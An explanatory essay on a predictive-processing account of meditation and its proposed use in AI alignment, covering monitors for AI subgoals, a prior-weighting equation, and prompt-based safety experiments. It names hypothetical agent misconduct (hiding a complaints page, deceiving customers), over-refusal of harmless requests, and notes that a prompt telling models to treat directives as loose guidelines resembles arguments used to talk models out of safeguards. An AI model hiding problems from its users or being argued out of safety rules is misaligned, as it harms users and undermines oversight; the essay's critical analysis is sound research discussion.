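Cessation, in which a meditator reports that all experience briefly stopped, is the extreme case for the model. Laukkonen co-authored an EEG study of cessation by Chowdhury and colleagues (2023). Prest and Berryman report that the study followed a single advanced meditator and found a decrease in the "alpha" rhythm towards the back of the head. Researchers often use alpha as a measure of top-down processing, so the decrease is consistent with the predictive hierarchy shutting down. Repeated recordings make the pattern more reliable for this meditator, but they cannot show that others share it.

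Lieberman and colleagues found that alpha generally increases in focused attention. If less alpha means less top-down processing, then focused attention should involve more top-down processing. This is compatible with the 2021 model, since keeping attention on the breath takes control, but it means that alpha does not fall steadily from one end of the continuum to the other.

Weaker communication between brain regions would be similarly hard to interpret. It would be useful evidence that something physical happens when meditators report a gap, especially since they can identify the gap only afterwards. But deep sleep and anaesthesia are also thought to disrupt communication in the brain, and almost any theory of consciousness would predict a change when experience stops. The recordings would support this model only if they showed that activity linked to abstract beliefs fades first and activity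 linked to simple sensations fades last.

Two explanations of cessation already differ enough to test. Prest and Berryman think confidence in beliefs falls level by level until even the lowest-level beliefs can't support an experience. Atad and colleagues suggest that in nirodha samāpatti, an advanced state that ends in cessation, brain activity may become so unpredictable that consciousness is lost. If they are right, the complexity of brain activity should keep rising until the meditator loses consciousness, whereas it falls in anaesthesia and deep sleep.

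### Temporary states and lasting traits

Nearly all these experiments compare meditation with another condition, usually rest, on the same day. They therefore examine a temporary state, whereas the model also claims that practice changes people in daily life. Temporary and lasting effects are easy to confuse in these comparisons because long practice may change how people rest.

Meditation can increase the complexity of brain activity even if experienced meditators have less complex activity than beginners. In a study by Kakumanu and colleagues, which Atad and colleagues include, complexity rose from rest to meditation in beginners and in teachers, yet experienced meditators scored lower than beginners both at rest and while meditating. As a hypothetical example, if beginners scored 50 at rest and 55 in meditation while experts scored 40 and 48, the experts would show the larger increase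 but still have less complex brain activity in both conditions.

Showing that practice caused the lower scores is harder. People who complete 10,000 hours of meditation are unusual, and may have been unusual before they began. Studies that follow the same people over time avoid this problem, but Lieberman and colleagues say there are too few of them. Atad and colleagues found only four studies of lasting changes in complexity, three of which followed people through training lasting a month to a year. Three of the four pointed to lower complexity with practice, and the other gave mixed results.

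Even a well-established drop in complexity at rest would be hard to connect to the richer, more flexible thinking about possible futures that Laukkonen and Slagter think may follow meditation. The drop could mean that meditators imagine fewer futures, or that they imagine as many in a more orderly way. Researchers could test this more directly by asking people to plan for something uncertain before and after a year of meditation training, and measuring how many alternatives they consider and how easily they give up a plan that has stopped working.

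## How mindfulness and emptiness became design ideas for AI

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want without harming them. Most methods constrain a model from the outside, by training it on human ratings, giving it written rules or blocking its worst outputs. Laukkonen and colleagues argued in 2025 that such constraints may fail once a system is much more capable than the people who set them. They would prefer a system whose own picture of the world leads it to behave well, and they proposed four Buddhist principles for building one: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care.

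Laukkonen and his co-authors draw on the 2021 meditation model's idea that a mind can learn to loosen rigid priors, "flatten" its predictive hierarchy and give more weight to what is happening now. They illustrate the opposite with a climber so set on reaching the top of Everest that he steps over an injured man. In the model's terms, a high-level goal has outweighed what he sees. They fear that an AI system could get stuck on a goal in the same way, and suggest that openness to present needs could serve as a general rule for alignment.

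Attention to the present would not be enough to make the climber stop, since a thief could be just as attentive and notice only the injured man's wallet. When Laukkonen and his co-authors apply the story to a machine, they assume that the machine's objective already includes human needs. The 2021 model deals with taking habits apart and does not provide a wish to help. Boundless care, which comes from Buddhist ethics and earlier AI work by Doctor and colleagues (2022), is meant to provide it by making the system treat the suffering of others as an error of its own. Non-duality appears in the 2021 model as a practice. In the AI proposal, it means that the system stops treating itself as fundamentally separate from everyone else, so it should have no one else to exploit.

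Another difference is that a meditator loosens predictions for an hour and then gets up and plans the day, whereas an AI system would have to keep its beliefs open to revision while it was working.

### A monitor for attention

The proposal for mindfulness builds on *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action* (Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues, 2021), which models meta-awareness with three levels. Suppose the man with the sore knee is trying to follow his breath. The first level of his model infers what he is sensing. The second infers whether his attention is on the breath or has wandered, and sets the precision of the sensory evidence accordingly. The third infers how aware he is of his own attention, and sets the precision of the evidence about that attention. When this awareness is low, signs of wandering get little weight, and he may think about his cancelled holiday for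 ten minutes before he notices. With high awareness, he notices quickly and performs the mental action of returning his attention to the breath.

According to *Metacognitive Feelings*, an article on predictive accounts of how people sense their own thinking, a simulated agent of this kind went through the cycles of drifting and refocusing that meditators report. Sandved-Smith and colleagues offered their model as a proof of concept and left fitting it to data for later. The simulation shows that such a mechanism could produce the cycle, but not whether brains use it.

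A "mindfulness module" in an AI system would look for new subgoals that conflict with ethical constraints, and for reasoning that has become too narrow. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reduce complaints about late deliveries, and the agent forms the subgoal of hiding the complaints page. The module should detect this before the agent acts, much as a meditator might notice a spiteful thought before saying it aloud. Laukkonen and colleagues add that the module should not serve any particular goal or measure of efficiency, because a narrow goal could otherwise "capture" the monitoring.

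But the three-level model only tracks attention. Its equation has no term for a goal or for whether a goal is bad. The meditator can tell that his mind has wandered because he knows he was supposed to stay with the breath. An AI monitor would need a similar standard and a way to recognise a subgoal inside a neural network. As an early sign of introspection, Laukkonen and his co-authors cite Binder and colleagues (2024), who found that language models could predict their own answers better than an outside observer could. This is real self-knowledge, but predicting whether one will choose A or B falls far short of noticing that one has begun to deceive someone.

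The model also has no level above the third to correct it. Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria offer a possible answer in *A beautiful loop* (2025), as part of a theory of consciousness. They propose a "hyper-model" that tracks and controls precision at every layer, while the system continually shares its beliefs with itself. They call this sharing epistemic depth, and think it gives the system's model of the world the knowledge that it exists. The appeal for alignment is that the hyper-model could keep any part of the system from quietly becoming overcommitted to one objective by lowering that part's confidence. But this control also makes a mistake in the hyper-model more dangerous, because if it wrongly assigned high confidence to a harmful subgoal, it could strengthen that subgoal at every layer.

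### Emptiness as an equation

Emptiness sounds mysterious as a claim about the universe, but Laukkonen and colleagues think it is almost obvious when applied to AI, because whatever an AI system represents is only a product of its programming and training. A system that took this into account should give less precision to its high-level priors. They write this as:

F = ∫ q(s) log[q(s) / (p(o|s) p(s)^α)] ds

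Here s is a possible state of the world and o is what the system observes. The prior, p(s), is the probability the system assigned to each state before the observation. The likelihood, p(o|s), is the probability of the observation if that state is the true one. q(s) is the system's resulting belief, and α sets the weight given to the prior. The integral sums over all states. F is the free energy, which measures how badly q(s) fits the prior and the evidence together, and the system chooses the q(s) that minimizes F.

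To find that belief, let Z be the total of p(o|s) p(s)^α over all states, and let q*(s) = p(o|s) p(s)^α / Z. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities in q*(s) add up to 1. The equation then becomes:

F = ∫ q(s) log[q(s) / q*(s)] ds − log Z

The integral now measures how far q is from q*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Since Z does not depend on q, F is smallest when q = q*, which gives:

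q(s) ∝ p(o|s) p(s)^α

∝ means "is proportional to". When α is 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief, and when α is 0, the prior has no influence. If the prior is a bell curve, α multiplies its precision. For the woman at the bus stop, an α of 0.25 would lower her prior precision from 4 to 1 and raise her estimate from 12 minutes to 15.

Suppose an AI agent planning lorry routes assigns a probability of 0.9 to a bridge being open. A driver then sends a message suggesting that the bridge is closed. The agent assigns such a message a probability of 0.2 if the bridge is open and 0.8 if it is closed.

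- With α = 1, "open" gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and "closed" gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The agent's belief that the bridge is open is 0.18/0.26, or 0.69.
- With α = 0.5, the priors become their square roots, 0.949 and 0.316. "Open" gets 0.190 and "closed" gets 0.253, so the belief falls to 0.43.
- With α = 0, only the message counts, and the belief is 0.20.

The agent therefore favours the bridge in the first case and a detour in the other two, even though the message is the same. Its preference switches at an α of about 0.63.

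The equation is simpler than the meditation model: it has one α for all states and no layers, so it leaves out the claim that the most abstract predictions fade first. Engineers could give each layer its own α, which would be closer to what Laukkonen and colleagues describe in words. Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest that the system could learn how much weight to give its priors.

*Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering* describes a small neural network that adjusts a similar setting by itself. After the network had learned four repeating patterns, the researchers gave it one of them as input. It tended to switch to a low setting, at which the input dominated, when its recent errors grew large, and back to relying on its priors when the errors became very small. This seems more sensible than a permanently low α, because the network relies less on its priors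 when they predict poorly. However, four repeating patterns are much easier to predict than the environments AI agents work in.

### Learning that nothing lasts

Laukkonen and his co-authors would like the system to discover emptiness for itself rather than have engineers fix α at a low value, which would be another constraint from outside. One route is to let the system learn that everything is impermanent, which in statistical terms is a belief that the world is volatile. Old evidence goes out of date faster in a volatile world, so new evidence should count for more.

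The woman's prior precision of 4 corresponds to a variance of 0.25. If she thinks the timetable keeps changing, she might add 0.75 to the variance to allow for any changes since she last took the bus. The variance and precision are then both 1, so her estimate is again 15 minutes. This time she has a reason for giving her old belief less weight, and she would give it more if the timetable turned out to be stable.

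That makes learned impermanence better than a fixed setting, but it also limits what learned impermanence can do. A system that learned accurately would become very sure of things that do not change, so it would not hold every belief lightly. It is also unclear how the lesson would carry over from facts to goals. An agent may learn that bridges close and prices rise, but it cannot infer from either whether it should deceive customers.

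### The danger of loosening good beliefs

The bridge calculation also applies to fraud. Suppose the agent handles payments and assigns a probability of 0.9 that any unexpected request to change a supplier's bank details is fraudulent. It then receives a convincing request. It expects a request this convincing with a probability of 0.2 if the sender is a fraudster and 0.8 if the sender is the real supplier. With α = 1, it puts the probability of fraud at 0.69 and holds the payment. With α = 0.5, it puts the probability at 0.43 and may well send the money.

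A lower α weakens good priors along with bad ones and gives more influence to whoever controls the input, including people trying to talk an AI system out of its safeguards. Laukkonen and colleagues treat goals as priors too, and want the system to hold them lightly. That would also mean loosening a firm reluctance to hurt people. In one sample prompt, they suggest instructing a model to treat its directives as "contextually sensitive guidelines rather than fixed imperatives". Someone trying to argue a model out of a safety rule could use much the same words.

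Laukkonen has also studied false insights, in which a wrong idea comes with the sudden conviction of an "aha" moment. *Metacognitive Feelings* describes a model in which this feeling is a mental shortcut that captures attention and lets a person act quickly under uncertainty. Such shortcuts sometimes mislead. Relaxing a prior makes room for a different belief, but it doesn't favour a true one. Laukkonen and his co-authors reply that a system with genuine meta-awareness could investigate whether its insights were correct. This is reasonable, but it makes the safety of emptiness depend on how well the system monitors itself.

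Laukkonen and his co-authors propose boundless care as their main safeguard. They warn of "cold wisdom", an understanding of emptiness without compassion, and accept that emptiness and non-duality may not produce good motives by themselves. Their equation for care raises the precision of signs that others are in distress, so that the system takes those signs very seriously. This works in the opposite direction from emptiness.

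The difficulty is whether the system should also hold care lightly. If it should, a clever argument could weaken that care. If not, the design depends on a fixed value, which may be wise but is much closer to the conventional methods that Laukkonen and colleagues criticise. They would probably answer that care does not need to be fixed in place because it arises naturally once a mind sees that self and other are not separate. Yet they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of people becoming kinder after non-dual insights, which are hard to produce in a laboratory, and that people can misuse contemplative insights, as a sinister guru does. They think a machine could avoid this because its builders could make the insight part of its world model, which assumes that the builders know how to do so.

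Laukkonen and his co-authors also say that an AI system would not have to experience emptiness to benefit from it. They say they use active inference to describe their ideas, not as a requirement, so they can apply the principles to ordinary language models. They suggest adding a "wisdom charter" to a model's training, rewarding it for questioning rigid assumptions as it reasons, or just changing its prompt.

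They also suggest raising its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T. This resembles α, but it acts on the output, after the agent has taken the evidence into account. A temperature of 2 would reduce the agent's 0.69 for "open" to 0.60. The agent would try the detour more often, but no temperature could make it the first choice, which halving α did.

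### Prompting language models

Laukkonen and colleagues tried the simplest option in a pilot test with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They submitted 100 prompts from AILuminate, a collection of potentially harmful requests, both unchanged and with each of six kinds of contemplative instruction. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| Instruction | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
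| Prior relaxation | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles | 74.7 |

The combined prompt improved the score by 15.3 points, a large effect (d = 0.96). Emptiness alone gave the smallest improvement, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). "Prior relaxation", a two-step version of emptiness, did better, but its first step also had GPT-4o list the harms that different answers could cause. Listing harms might have helped even without any mention of priors.

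The scoring favoured the contemplative prompts. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40% of the score, and admitting uncertainty another 10%. The combined prompt asked for compassion and honesty about uncertainty, so GPT-4o could gain points by following instructions without giving a safer answer. The study also didn't compare these prompts with an ordinary request to be careful and kind.

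In a later abstract, Laukkonen and colleagues add a result from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. The prompts increased cooperation and joint reward, with an effect of more than seven standard deviations. An effect that large usually occurs because answers within each condition hardly varied, so it does little to show how much the change would matter elsewhere.

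A developer's small replication shows why more cooperation is not always better. In *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, Shimo had models play 20-round games against six fixed strategies, once per model and condition. With a contemplative prompt, the small model Qwen 2.5's cooperation rose from 52.5% to 99.2%. It kept cooperating even against an opponent that always betrayed it, and lost 96 points to 1. Laukkonen and his co-authors call this danger "dumb compassion".

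Two other models changed much less, and Shimo concluded that smarter models resist such prompts. But the prompt's wording may partly explain the smaller changes. In results from the project's code repository, *contemplative agent rules*, a custom prompt raised the newer Qwen 3.5's cooperation only from 62.5% to 68.3%, while a prompt closer to the original paper's raised it to 91.7%.

More careful follow-ups began to appear in 2026. In *Toward Contemplative LLM* (2026), Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues present software for comparing models on mental-health benchmarks. They plan to use it to test contemplative principles, but they were still developing the part that handles prompts, so they had no results on the principles yet.

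In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tested a 171-word contemplative prompt on eight models, using 300 dangerous requests about subjects such as chemistry and medicine. A separate model judged only whether each answer was safe, so answers earned no extra points for a compassionate tone. Without a prompt, three models answered safely more than 90% of the time, while the other five ranged from 36% to 72%. The contemplative prompt sharply increased the number of safe answers.

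A model can also look safe by refusing everything, so they tried 250 harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a program). The contemplative prompt increased refusals only slightly. Telling models that they were tax accountants who help clients evade taxes also made them safer on the dangerous requests, but largely by making them refuse harmless ones too. This is the best evidence so far that the contemplative prompt does something useful, although the comparison that accounts for both kinds of request covers only four models.

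It is less clear that the contemplative content is responsible. Across models and prompts, answers became safer as models moved towards treating moral standards as relative (a correlation of 0.66). That could reflect emptiness, but the same shift also correlated with more refusals of harmless requests (0.53). In another part of the study, Lopez-Sola and colleagues let two copies of a model talk freely for 60 messages. These conversations often turned spiritual, and the models generally gave safer answers afterwards. With one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful answers less common.

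None of these experiments tests the precision mechanism. A prompt adds text to a model's input and leaves its trained weights unchanged. The model may use more tentative language because the prompt asks for it, without changing how much it relies on old beliefs and new evidence. To test this, researchers could give a model a belief of known strength and evidence of known reliability, as in the bridge example, and see whether a prompt about emptiness moves its estimate from 0.69 towards 0.43. They would also need to include cases like the fraudulent payment, where the model should keep its original belief.
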